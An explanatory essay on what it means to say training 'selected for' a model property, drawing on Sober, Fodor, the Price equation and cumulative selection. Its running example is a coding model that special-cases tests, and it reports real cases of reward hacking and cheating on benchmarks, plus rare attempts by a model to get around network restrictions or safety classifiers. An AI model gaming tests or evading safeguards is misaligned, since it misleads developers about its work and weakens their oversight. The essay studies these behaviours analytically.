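# What it means to say that training selected for a property of a model

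## Training runs, checkpoints and seeds

A program trains a machine-learning model by adjusting the numbers inside it, a little at a time, so that the model's outputs score better on some measure. When the finished model has a striking trait, people often say that training "selected for" it. They say this about reward hacking (scoring well by a route the developer did not intend), circuits inside the network, and motives such as a wish to please the grader. The phrase comes from evolutionary biology and implies that the model has the trait because the trait improved the score.

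Finding a trait in a model does not show that training selected for it. If a coding model cheats because the scoring rewarded cheating, the developer needs to fix the scoring. If the cheating is a chance result of the random numbers used to start training, fixing the scoring may change nothing, while training again with different numbers might remove it. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard's Kempner Institute, drew a similar distinction between asking how a finished model works, as most of her colleagues do, and asking why it came to work that way, as she does.

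### One gradient step

A neural network is a very long formula. The weights are its adjustable numbers, and the architecture is its shape, which normally stays fixed while training changes the weights. The objective is the quantity that training is set up to lower or raise. It can be a loss to be lowered, which measures how wrong the outputs are, or a reward to be raised, which scores what the model did. Large language models are usually trained with both. They first go through a long stretch of predicting the next word in ordinary text (pretraining), then shorter stages that include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts.

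A model with one weight shows how gradient steps work. The model predicts y = w·x, and its only training example is x = 2 with correct answer 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2 and the loss, which is the squared error (2w − 6)², is 16. The gradient is the slope of the loss as w changes. Here it is 4(2w − 6) = −16, which is negative, so raising w lowers the loss. A gradient step moves the weight against the slope by the size of the gradient times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. Another step gives w = 2.28 and a loss of 2.07. The steps shrink as w approaches 3, where the loss is zero. A real network updates all its weights at once, using a small batch of examples at each step.

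Training on reward works the same way with the sign flipped. Suppose a model can answer a programming task either by writing a general solution or by hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect. One weight w sets the probability of hard-coding, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), and training starts at w = 0, so p = 0.5. Hard-coding always passes and earns 1, while a general solution passes 40% of the time. Average reward is then 0.4 + 0.6p, or 0.7 at the start, and its slope in w is 0.6·p(1 − p) = 0.15. A step with a learning rate of 2 raises w to 0.3 and p to 0.57. The slope depends only on the difference in average reward between the two options and on how much p changes with w, so whether hard-coding counts as cheating doesn't affect the update.

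Because of the factor p(1 − p), the slope is only about 0.0006 at p = 0.001, so training barely reinforces a behavior that the model almost never tries, even if it would earn a high reward. In practice, training also has to estimate the slope from sampled attempts. At p = 0.001, a batch of 100 attempts contains no hard-coded ones about nine times out of ten, so which behaviors get reinforced depends partly on chance.

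### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, from initial weights to final weights. A checkpoint is the model's weights saved at one moment during a run. When someone tests "the model", they test a checkpoint, usually the last one.

The recipe for a training run (architecture, data, objective, settings) leaves many choices to chance. The computer makes these choices with a generator that turns one number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the main random choices: the initial weights, the order of the data, alterations to the training examples, and dropout, which sets some of the network's internal outputs to zero at random during training. In reinforcement learning, the attempts that the model samples are also random.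 A new seed can change the contents of the training sequences as well as their order. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained small language models from many seeds with software that shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produced sequences that no other seed's run contained.

Training runs that start from different weights can end at different weights, even if every run descends toward low loss, because many settings of the weights can give the same loss. If the single weight in the example above is replaced with a product of two weights, a·b, any pair whose product is 3 gives zero loss. With small steps, a run that starts at a = b = 1 ends near a = b = 1.73, a run that starts at a = b = −1 ends near a = b = −1.73, and a run that starts at a = 2, b = 0.5 ends near a = 2.33, b = 1.29. All three resulting models make the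 same predictions. A large network has far more weight settings that give low loss, and the models they produce may make different predictions on inputs outside the training data.

Two training runs with the same seed can still diverge, because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because it rounds down each time, but adding the two small numbers first gives a total of 1.01. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train networks split long sums into thousands of parts computed in parallel, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs with all other randomness removed matched exactly on ordinary processors, but their weights diverged within 100 steps on GPUs. The same seed can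 also produce different random numbers on different machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) compared random numbers drawn from one seed on five types of GPU. The numbers matched on all five when up to 40,960 were drawn at a time, but at 40,961 one of the older chips produced different numbers.

Such discrepancies sound negligible, but training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three passes through the data, one copy scored 41% and the other 31%. Both finished at about 90%, yet over many repetitions these one-bit changes produced roughly as much spread in the final results as entirely new initial weights did. (Equal scores can hide differences: models that differed only in their random choices disagreed on about one test image in ten.)

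It is less clear how long the sensitivity lasts. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) nudged one of two copies of a network once and held all other randomness fixed. Nudging a single weight early in training reliably sent the copies to different solutions, but the effect fell off quickly for later nudges. Summers and Dinneen, however, found nearly the full spread in accuracy when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a single nudge disturbs training less than noise that continues to the end, and Kwok's group mainly measured whether the two final networks lie in the same low-loss region, not how much their accuracy varies.

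Developers can now choose to remove hardware noise from training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its training software adds numbers in a fixed order with minimal loss of speed. Getting identical results across different kinds of chip takes more resources. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model so that outsiders can recompute every training step, bit for bit, on commodity hardware. They estimate that this takes about five times the resources of well-optimized ordinary software. Exact replay is useful for auditing, but it provides no evidence about other seeds because it reproduces the same weights, including their quirks.

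### A model that special-cases its tests

Suppose a developer trains a coding model with reinforcement learning and rewards it whenever its program passes a visible set of tests. When asked for a function that recognizes prime numbers, the final checkpoint sometimes writes a program that returns "prime" for 7 and 13, the two primes in the tests, and "not prime" for everything else. This practice, which programmers call special-casing, produces a program that passes the tests but is wrong about 11.

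Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (the safety document released with the model) describes a real case in which the model wrote code that simply returned the values the tests expected. It typically did this after trying several general solutions that failed, and it often said so in a code comment. The behavior was too rare in normal use to show up in user testing, but automated classifiers detected it in training transcripts. Newer models still cheat on tasks. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, cheated in 8.0% of runs across 25 ordinary task scenarios.

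"The model special-cases its tests" names a property of a checkpoint, but the word "property" covers several kinds of thing:

- A behavior is what the model does in a given kind of situation. Testers detect it by putting the model in that situation many times and counting.
- A capability is what the model can do when something draws it out. Testers look for the best performance they can get, for instance by refining the prompt and keeping the best of many attempts.
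- An internal feature or circuit is a part of the network that does a particular job, such as registering that a test file is present. Researchers detect it by finding activity that tracks the job, then altering that activity to see whether the output changes.
- A motive is what the model's behavior aims at, such as getting the tests to pass. Testers infer it from choices in situations where different motives would lead to different acts.

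Behaviors are the easiest properties to pin down. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written specification, for example by changing one expected answer from 2 to 3. A model can then pass only by cheating, such as by special-casing or editing the tests. On one set of these tasks, changing only the wording of the prompt moved the cheating rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 92% to 1%. So a behavior belongs to a checkpoint in a stated setting, and its rate means little without that setting. The rate also depends on the denominator. *Countdown-Code* (2026) calculates the hacking rate only over solutions that pass the visible tests, because a model that failed every test would otherwise look perfectly honest.

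The inferences get shakier further down the list. Saphra warned in Quanta Magazine that switching off a neuron may damage a skill merely because the neuron interacts strongly with the rest of the network. Motives are even harder to observe directly. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that the model made rare attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers, and judged that these attempts served the user's task, not an independent goal. That judgment is an interpretation of the actions, perhaps a good one. So for the coding model, "training selected for special-casing" could refer to the habit of writing lookup tables, a circuit that detects test files, or a drive to pass tests by any means. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

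### Four answers to one question

Why does this checkpoint special-case its tests? There are at least four answers, and each could be true of the same observed behavior.

Special-casing raised reward during training because attempts that special-cased passed more often than attempts that did not. Gradient steps made special-casing more likely for that reason, which is what people usually mean when they say that training selected for a property.

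Alternatively, special-casing may have come along with something else that raised reward. Reading the test file closely helps a model write correct general programs. If training strengthened close reading, a habit of copying values out of the file could have grown with it, even if the copying never improved a score. Saphra gave an example of a prominent trait that looks necessary but isn't. Image classifiers develop neurons that respond strongly to one class, such as cats, and performance improved when researchers prevented these neurons from forming.

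A third possibility is that the model special-cases by default. Public code is full of hard-coded values, so a model might learn the habit in pretraining, before it receives any reward. The architecture and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) might also make a short lookup table easier to learn than a general algorithm that scores equally well, which machine-learning researchers call an inductive bias.

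Finally, the special-casing may be an accident of this seed. Perhaps a few lucky hard-coded attempts turned up in an early batch, and with most other seeds the model would have found general solutions first and stuck with them.

These answers can overlap. In the reward example above, sampling luck determined whether hard-coding appeared at all, and reward then made it common. But the answers have different implications for what would happen under changed conditions. If special-casing had stopped earning reward, it would have faded or never taken hold under the reward answer, but could have persisted under the default answer. A seed accident would probably vanish with a new seed.

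Anthropic attributed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's special-casing to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. This is plausible, since developers are likely to reward passing tests. The classifier hits in the training transcripts are consistent with this explanation, but also with a habit left over from pretraining, which would show up in the same transcripts. A comparison run in which special-casing received no reward would help distinguish the two explanations, but the system card's account of the behavior does not include one.

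### Why there is usually only one run

Such comparisons are rare at the largest scale because each run takes so much computation. Donaghy and colleagues needed 29.5 days on 48 GPUs to train a model with 1.6 billion weights. Ordinary software would have taken about a fifth of that time, but frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. van der Wal and colleagues used ten seeds at each of five model sizes, but lacked the computing power to go beyond 410 million weights. They mention that another group trained ten 7-billion-weight models from different seeds but has not published the intermediate checkpoints. A developer who could afford a second full run of a frontier model has little commercial reason to repeat the first with a new seed, because the new model would be about as good as the existing one and the same money could go toward a better one. Repeating only the last stages from a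 saved checkpoint is cheaper, but then every repeat shares the same pretraining.

A developer does have many checkpoints from the one run. Each run in *PolyPythias* has 154, closely spaced over the first thousand steps and then one every thousand steps to the end, and Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of a model during training. These records can show when special-casing appeared and whether it grew. But they are not independent trials, because each checkpoint is trained from the one before and all 154 come from a single seed. Outsiders tend to have less to work with. Saphra told Quanta that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one run of a large model is even rarer.

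A claim that training selected for special-casing seems to be about what would have happened if special-casing had not been rewarded, or if the seed had been different. The developer has only one run, with one seed, in which special-casing was rewarded. What would make the claim true of that run, and what observations would count for or against it?

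## Selection for a property and selection of a property

Biologists have the same trouble with living things, because traits that occur together spread through a population together, including the ones that do no good. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Creatures with hearts outlived creatures without them, so the noise became as common as the pumping, though it presumably didn't help them survive. In the terms the philosopher Elliott Sober introduced in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, there was selection *for* pumping blood but only selection *of* making a noise.

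### A toy that sorts balls

Sober illustrated the distinction with a child's toy, which he described again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). Disks with holes divide a container into levels, and the holes get smaller from top to bottom. The container holds balls of three colors. All the red balls are large, all the yellow ones are medium and all the green ones are small. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls fall to the bottom, the yellow ones stop in the middle and the red ones stay on top.

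Suppose reaching the bottom counts as success. Then there was selection of small balls and of green balls, since the balls at the bottom are both small and green. But there was selection for smallness only. The balls got through the holes because they were small, and their color made no difference.

For organisms, the definitions are as follows:

- There is selection for trait T in a population if and only if having T "causes organisms to have enhanced reproductive success in that population".
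- There is selection of trait T if individuals with T have a higher average fitness (ability to survive and reproduce) than individuals without it.

Sober (2008) pointed out in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* that the word "cause" appears only in the definition of "selection for". An observer can establish selection of green balls just by comparing how green balls and other balls fared. If the green balls are exactly the small balls, comparing small balls with the others gives the same result. In a causal claim, however, replacing "small" with "green" can turn a true sentence into a false one. "They fell because they were small" is true and "they fell because they were green" is false, even though both sentences are about the same balls.

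The definitions carry over to training if better scores on the objective take the place of reproductive success. There is selection for a property P when having P itself causes better scores, and so causes training to keep or strengthen P. There is selection of P when P goes with better scores, whether or not it causes them. (Sober's definition is about a population, and it is a separate question whether a single training run contains one.)

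There can also be selection for a trait without selection of it. Sober imagined two types of animal, one better at resisting disease and the other better at escaping predators, with advantages that cancel exactly. Neither type gains on the other, yet both traits save lives. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes a laboratory study of water boatmen, a kind of aquatic insect, that comes close to this case. When males competed, large bodies helped them mate and large clawlike segments on the front legs hindered them. But larger males also tended to have larger segments, so mating success did not vary with segment size. Similarly, if a coding model special-cases its tests at a steady rate throughout training, special-casing may still have affected reward, because something that came along with it may have lowered reward as much as special-casing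 raised it.

The toy is a useful but partial picture of selection. It filters balls by holding some back, but Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, showed that selection can happen when nothing is held back. In his computer animation, blue balls triple every generation, red balls double, and none ever dies. One ball of each color becomes 243 blue balls and 32 red ones after five generations. Training is even less like the toy, because the toy's balls keep their size and color while a model's weights change at every step, so the definition has to carry over to training rather than the details of the toy.

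### Fodor's argument that there is no fact of the matter

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that the distinction could not bear the weight biologists put on it. His example was a frog that snaps at flies. Where frogs live, small dark moving things are nearly always flies, so a frog that snaps at small dark things catches as many flies as a frog that snaps at flies. Was there selection for catching flies, or for catching small dark things? Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argued that natural selection cannot settle such questions, and he later expanded the argument into a book, *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. In Sober's reconstruction, it concerns two traits, T and T*, that always occur together, and it has four premises:

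1. If there was selection for T and not for T*, then certain counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened in other circumstances) must be true. Roughly, if T and T* had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not.
2. Those counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with purposes, or if there are laws about which traits there is selection for.
3. Natural selection has no mind, so it has no purposes.
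4. There are no such laws.

The conclusion is that there is never selection for T without selection for T*. If the argument works, biologists can't find out which trait mattered because there is no fact about which one did.

Fodor explained the role of purposes with a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at market. The zinnias that sell best happen to have elaborate roots, which she may not know about. She is still selecting for market value, because that is what she has in mind, whereas nature has nothing in mind. Fodor also argued that whether a trait helps an animal depends on almost everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being big is good for some creatures and bad for others, so there is no general law that big beats small. He compared this to getting rich. Each rich person's wealth has an explanation, but there is probably no theory of getting rich as such.

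### What settles it

Sober replied in 2008 that "selection for" is a causal notion, so anyone who denies that selection is ever for one trait and not for another that occurs with it must also deny many ordinary causal facts. For example, biologists have good evidence that resistance to the insecticide DDT helped agricultural pests survive.

Sober also found the weak point of the argument in Fodor's own discussion of the toy. In Fodor's version, the filter has round holes, the round marbles are red, and the square marbles are other colors. Only red marbles get through, but Fodor agreed that a round green marble would have gone through too, had there been one. He wrote that this is true because of the structure of the mechanism, which can't let through anything that isn't round. The mechanism is neither an agent nor a law of selection, so the second premise leaves out an option. Sober asked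 why the mechanisms by which animals live and die can't ground the counterfactual if a filter can.

He also rejected the fourth premise. A law can include the circumstances it depends on, as the law of gravity includes masses and distances. In the biologist R. A. Fisher's model of sex ratios, for example, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters if the population mates randomly and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise.

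On this account the causal facts come first, and the counterfactual about the green marble expresses them. Experiments can test such counterfactuals. Researchers could muffle the heart's noise without affecting its pumping, or stop the pumping while keeping the noise. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable each one separately in the laboratory. Sober noted that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accepted that there is a fact about which of two linked traits causes reproductive success, and denied only that natural selection can distinguish between them. But selection for a trait is by definition the trait's causing reproductive success, so natural selection does not also need to distinguish between the traits.

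This reply seems right about hearts and marbles, where the two traits play different parts in the mechanism. It helps less when the candidates are steps in one causal chain. Some philosophers have used counterfactuals like the marble's to work out what a frog's brain state represents. If small dark things had not been flies, they say, the snapping would never have evolved, so the frog represents flies. According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011), Goode and Griffiths objected in *The misuse of Sober's selection for/selection of distinction* (1995) that the same reasoning can be carried further. If flies had not been nourishing, frogs would have evolved to catch something else, and if nourishment had not raised fitness, they would have evolved to catch something different again. By this reasoning, the frog represents "a fitness-enhancing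 thing", and so does every other animal with evolved representations. Artiga concluded that both sides had misapplied Sober's distinction.

The distinction separates properties that caused selection from properties that merely accompanied them. It was not designed to pick the best description of a single cause, and this limit can lead to mistakes in claims about AI motives. Everything that reinforcement learning strengthens through reward got reward, so in a sense every such run selects for getting reward. That is as uninformative as saying that evolution selects for fitness, and it gives no reason to think that a particular model *wants* reward.

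### A camouflage test

Fodor also asked whether polar bears were "selected for being white or for matching their environment", and answered "Search me". The writer Steven Poole, who quotes the question on his blog, first responded that these are one trait for polar bears in the wild. That is true on snow, but an experimenter could separate them by changing the ground or the coat. On dark rock, bears dyed dark would match and white bears wouldn't. If the dyed bears caught more seals there, and white bears still did better on snow, then matching would help the bears, and whiteness would help only where it produces a match.

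A result like that would show that camouflage causes hunting success, but not that natural selection is itself a cause. Mohan Matthen, André Ariew and some other philosophers deny that it is, a position that Huneman (2011) calls "statisticalist" in *Natural Selection*. On their view, all the causes are events in the lives of individual animals, such as a bear getting close to a seal and eating, or being spotted and going hungry. The rising share of camouflaged bears is the total of many such events, and selection is not an additional cause. The experiment changes what happens to individual bears, so it is evidence about causes at that level. Sober had similarly compared an organism's overall fitness to life expectancy, which summarizes the things that affect how long a person lives. Luque reports that Sober thought overall fitness, like life expectancy, could not cause anything.

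Claims about training can hold however this dispute is resolved. "Training selected for special-casing" can mean that special-casing raised the reward on particular attempts, and that the resulting updates made special-casing more likely. The claim need not refer to any force beyond the gradient steps. Huneman similarly argues that, on a counterfactual account of causation, natural selection consists in traits making a difference to how common they become.

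### Passing the tests and doing what the user wants

In the running example, the coding model special-cased weak tests, so some programs passed the tests during training without doing what the user wanted. Suppose instead that the tests were good, and the programs that passed were exactly the ones the user would have been happy with. Did training select for passing the tests or for doing what the user wants?

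Training does involve an agent with purposes. The developer wanted useful programs, so by the standard of Fodor's zinnia breeder this might look like selection for usefulness. But Granny inspects the flowers herself. The developer wrote some tests and left a program to do the scoring, and after that the developer's wishes had no effect on any particular reward. The scoring program is a mechanism like the filter, and it also gives answers for cases that never came up:

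| Attempt | Passes the tests | Does what the user wants | Reward | Occurred in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program, good test | yes | yes | 1 | yes |
| Broken program, good test | no | no | 0 | yes |
| Lookup table, weak test | yes | no | 1 | no |
| Correct program, wrong test | no | yes | 0 | no |

The two cases that never occurred are this example's green round marbles. In both, reward goes with passing. (The altered tests in *ImpossibleBench* are cases like the last one.)

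Unlike greenness, correctness was also selected for under Sober's definition, since correct programs pass good tests because they are correct. Correctness led to reward by making programs pass. The user's wanting the program made no difference, because if the user had wanted something else while the program and the tests stayed the same, the reward would have been the same. Polar bears differ in this respect, because changing the ground under a bear changes how well it hunts.

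It is harder to say whether training selected for a motive than for a property of programs, because the scoring mechanism acts directly on programs. One version of the model might aim to pass the tests, and another to do what the user wants. If the two goals never conflict in training, both versions could write the same programs and earn the same rewards. There may well be selection for each motive compared with carelessness. But Sober's definition compares a trait with the alternatives that are present, and neither of these motives scores better than the other. Fodor made the same point about reinforcement, which he thought closely resembled selection. He argued that reinforcement can't distinguish between mental states that have different contents but cause the same behavior.

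Tasks on which the two motives lead to different programs would distinguish them, so it matters whether training could have included any. Suppose the developer has a pool of 10,000 tasks, one of which has a wrong test, and each training run draws 2,000 tasks at random. Four in five runs won't include the task with the wrong test, and in those runs no update favors either motive over the other for its effect on reward. In the remaining runs, a model that aims to pass the tests scores better on that task. The recipe therefore slightly favors aiming to pass the tests, even though most individual runs do not.

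Now suppose that no run could have met such a case. Every task asks for a function on the whole numbers from 1 to 100, the user cares about nothing else, and the tests check all 100 answers correctly. Whatever the seed, a program passes if and only if it does what the user wants. The scoring program would still reward a lookup table on a weaker test, just as the filter would pass a green round marble even if nobody ever made one, but that doesn't explain why the model ended up with one motive and not the other. If the finished model turns out to care about tests more than users, the explanation has to be something other than reward, such as pretraining, inductive bias or a seed accident. Evidence of that motive, such as the model copying a typo from a test file after release, doesn't show that reward favored it.

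### Useful now, useful then, present because useful

Even when one property clearly does the causal work, "training selected for P" can run together three claims that need different evidence:

- P improves the objective now. Researchers can test this by removing the component responsible for P from the final checkpoint and seeing whether the score drops.
- P improved the objective during training. This needs evidence from the run itself, such as the same removal test on earlier checkpoints.
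- P is present because it improved the objective during training. This depends on what would have happened if P had not helped.

Biologists need the same distinction. Sober defines an adaptation by its history, as a trait that evolved because there was selection for it. Griffiths, in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, argues that much of biologists' talk about functions refers to what a part actually does and has nothing to do with history. Both uses are legitimate, but they shouldn't be mixed. For example, the thumping of the heart saves lives today because it helps doctors detect heart disease, but it did not save lives while hearts were evolving.

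A component of a model can likewise be useful now without having been useful in training. Suppose the last gradient step of a run happens to produce a component that catches arithmetic errors. Removing it lowers the model's score, but training ended before the model ever used it. Saphra's example of neurons that respond to one class suggests a more realistic case. Switching one off may lower the finished network's accuracy, but that drop would be poor evidence that such neurons helped during training, because networks that never formed them did better.

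A property can improve the objective throughout training and yet be present for some other reason. Suppose that, in the earlier reward example, pretraining already left the model hard-coding in 999 attempts out of 1,000. Hard-coding still raises reward, so there is selection for it in Sober's sense. But the slope is as small as when the model almost never hard-codes, and a step with a learning rate of 2 raises the probability of hard-coding by only about one in a million. If the developer had rewarded both kinds of solution equally from the start, the slope would have been zero and the model would still hard-code 99.9% of the time, so the model has this habit because of pretraining.

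A property can also be present because it once helped, even though it no longer does, like a vestigial organ. Removing the component that produces it would leave the score unchanged, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that training had never selected for the property.

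## Whether one training run contains selection at all

Sober defined selection for a trait in terms of a population whose members reproduce at different rates. A training run has one model, which never reproduces. So either people use "selection" loosely when they apply it to a run, or a run contains something that can stand in for a population.

The usual test comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes Lewontin's 1970 recipe for evolution by natural selection, which has three conditions:

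- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in body or behavior.
- Differential fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and their offspring tend to be alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

In ordinary gradient descent, each checkpoint closely resembles the one before, which is something like heredity. But only one set of weights exists at any moment, so there are no others for it to differ from or reproduce more than. The variation that selection requires might lie among whole models, across the successive states of one model, among a model's parts, or among its outputs.

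### What the Price equation measures

Biologists often describe selection with the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two terms. Let z be an individual's trait value and w its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the average number. Then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The other term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on natural selection describes the usual reading, in which the covariance represents selection and the other term represents inheritance.

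The coding model's attempts at a task can be treated as a small population. Suppose five of ten attempts special-case the tests and all five earn a reward of 1. Of the other five, two pass and earn 1, and three earn nothing. If a new batch copies the old attempts in proportion to their reward, it copies only the seven that earned 1. Five of those seven special-case the tests, so the share of special-casing rises from 50% to 71%. If the copying is perfect, the inheritance term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole change of 0.214. If one in ten copies of a special-cased program comes out as a general program instead, the inheritance term is −0.071 and the share rises only to 64%.

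Suppose also that every special-cased program, and no other, carries the comment "values as the tests expect". The scoring program ignores comments, so deleting this one would not change any reward. There was therefore selection of the comment but not for it. Yet the Price equation gives the same covariance with fitness, 0.214, for the comment and the special-casing, because both occur in the same five attempts. Collecting more attempts won't distinguish the two traits if they always occur together. If some attempts have one trait without the other, a regression can estimate the contribution of each with the other held fixed, but it can still mislead if the cause is a third trait that nobody recorded.

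The same covariance appears in the reward example from the first section, where the slope of average reward, 0.6·p(1 − p), equals the covariance between reward and hard-coding. At p = 0.5 it is 0.15, and dividing by the average reward of 0.7 gives 0.214 again. When training estimates the slope from a batch of attempts, it tends to strengthen whatever was more common in the rewarded attempts than in the rest. In any one batch, that can include idle comments.

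The Price equation applies to a training run, but this doesn't show that the run contains selection, because the equation applies to nearly everything. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses it to derive natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning algorithms from one formula. As the variants in a population get closer to their average, the regression of fitness on the trait becomes the slope of performance, and the formula then describes changes to a single set of weights. Frank calls stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on random batches of examples) a "quasi-population method" because it averages the slopes from many examples. He also says that the Price equation is just notation for describing change. That notation explains why the mathematics of evolution and training look alike, but it can't show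 which learning algorithms involve selection.

### Selection among whole models

On one view, no selection happens within a run. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) calls gradient descent within a run "developmental optimisation", by analogy with the growth of a single organism. On this account, each trained model is an organism. Models reproduce when developers fine-tune them, train new models to imitate them, or use them as a base for the next generation. Changes to the architecture, the data or the training method count as mutations.

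Such a population meets Lewontin's conditions if new models inherit much of their structure from old ones, if the lineages vary, and if developers are more likely to build on models that perform well in use. Dalla Riva needs stronger assumptions to carry over his full mathematical theory of populations. For example, developers must choose parent models in proportion to their fitness, and a model's fitness must not depend on which other models are around. He thinks these assumptions are more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny language models than for the commercial market. In his experiment with such a laboratory population, selection weakly but persistently lowered the average error over the generations.

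The division into levels is useful because the pressures at the two levels can differ. Pretraining pushes a model toward whatever helps it predict the next word, or piece of a word. Benchmarks and users influence which models get successors. Correct code and subtly broken code can look almost the same piece by piece, so next-word prediction may barely separate them, while a benchmark that runs the code separates them sharply. A trait could therefore spread among models because developers keep building on the ones that have it, even if no run ever strengthened the trait for its effect on the objective. (Developers also choose among finished runs, which adds another round of selection outside any single run.)

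But calling training "development" doesn't settle whether selection happened inside the run. The developer of the coding model wants to know whether special-casing grew because it earned reward, and growth alone is compatible with either answer. Dalla Riva claims only that his result about lineages does not imply that a single run follows the same population theory. Some philosophers think development in animals can itself include selection, as when a growing brain keeps some connections between neurons and loses others.

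### Cumulative selection without a population

Arthur thinks that selection needs no population. He is trying to explain how things like a clonal grove of aspens, or the Earth's whole system of life and climate, could become adapted although they have few or no rivals and don't reproduce in the usual way. He proposes a more general process, cumulative selection, which can happen to any system with changeable features if three conditions hold:

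- Variation: the features vary randomly over time.
- Differential persistence: some states of the system last longer than others.
- Memory: how long the current state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted.

His main illustration is a combination lock, which he adapts from examples by Richard Dawkins and Karen Neander. The lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and it opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take 26²³ tries on average, or about 10²⁵ years. Now suppose that each wheel stops once it shows the right letter. Even if the wheels have to stop in order from left to right, the average wait is at most 23 × 26 = 598 seconds, or about 10 minutes. If they can stop in any order, they make progress in parallel, and Arthur's formula, (ln 23 + 0.577) × 26, gives about 97 seconds.

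One lock is enough for this, and a large population is a poor substitute for memory. A billion people making a billion random tries each could expect to find a sequence of only about 12 letters. Memory also stops helping if wheels that show the right letter slip so often that gains disappear as fast as they come, which makes the search effectively random again.

Arthur answers the objection that selection by definition requires a population by saying that a diner can select a dish with only one copy of the menu. That reply concerns the English word, and the lock supports his view better. Its first wheel stays at M because M matches the combination, and it would have stayed there whatever color the wheel was. So the causal part of Sober's distinction applies even without a population. Sober's own toy, a sieve for beads, does have a population, but Arthur denies that it performs cumulative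 selection, because it filters a fixed collection and no new variation arises.

Arthur then applies the three conditions to neural networks. The features are the weights. Gradient steps on random batches of data make the weights vary. States far from the optimum have large gradients and change quickly, while states near it have small gradients and last longer. A small learning rate keeps each state close to the one before, which provides memory. Gradient steps aren't random variation, because they point toward lower loss. Arthur grants this but answers that letting biased search count "seems to do little harm". He compares it to selective breeding, in which breeders control the variation among offspring and Lewontin's conditions still hold.

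The comparison is imperfect, because breeders grow inferior plants and discard them, while a gradient step produces nothing to discard. But the bias itself looks harmless for claims about why a model has a property, since its direction depends on what would improve the score. Persistence is more of a problem. Arthur defines an adaptation as a feature value that makes a state last longer, but a network's state can last a long time without being any good. In the reward example, a model that almost never hard-codes earns close to the lowest possible average reward, yet training hardly changes it. So a habit's survival through a long stretch of training is weak evidence that training selected for it.

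### How closely mutation and selection match a gradient step

Random mutation and selection can produce the same average movement as a gradient step, without anyone calculating a slope. In the one-weight model from the first section, with loss (2w − 6)², suppose a parent at w = 1 has two offspring, at 0.99 and 1.01. Their losses are 16.16 and 15.84. One of them survives, and the better one's chance of surviving is one half plus half the difference in loss, or 0.66. The average move is then 0.01 × (0.66 − 0.34) = 0.0032 toward lower loss. For a parent at w = 2, the offspring have losses of 4.08 and 3.92, the better one survives with probability 0.58, and the average move is 0.0016. The slope of the loss is −16 at w = 1 and −8 at w = 2, so half the slope gives half the average move, as it would with a gradient step.

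With many weights, the average move still points straight down the slope, provided that:

1. a fixed objective assigns a score to every setting of the weights;
2. the weights are continuous and their number stays the same;
3. mutations are equally likely in every direction;
4. mutations are vanishingly small;
5. the population is a single parent or its two offspring;
6. offspring do not mix the traits of several parents.

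The last two conditions can be replaced by a large population that mixes its traits so thoroughly that it never splits into separate species. Real evolution violates all of these conditions to some degree. For example, the objective isn't fixed, because what helps an animal survive depends on the other animals around it.

One could argue that the match tells us little about training, because evolution and gradient descent share little beyond making small improvements with some randomness. The random scatter around the average step has a different shape in the two processes. The size of the mutation-and-selection step depends on the steepness of the slope in a way that many practical training methods deliberately change. And a real population spread over the possible settings of a large network would probably split into many separate lines of descent, more like a collection of runs than like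 one run. The condition about mixing assumes that this split doesn't happen.

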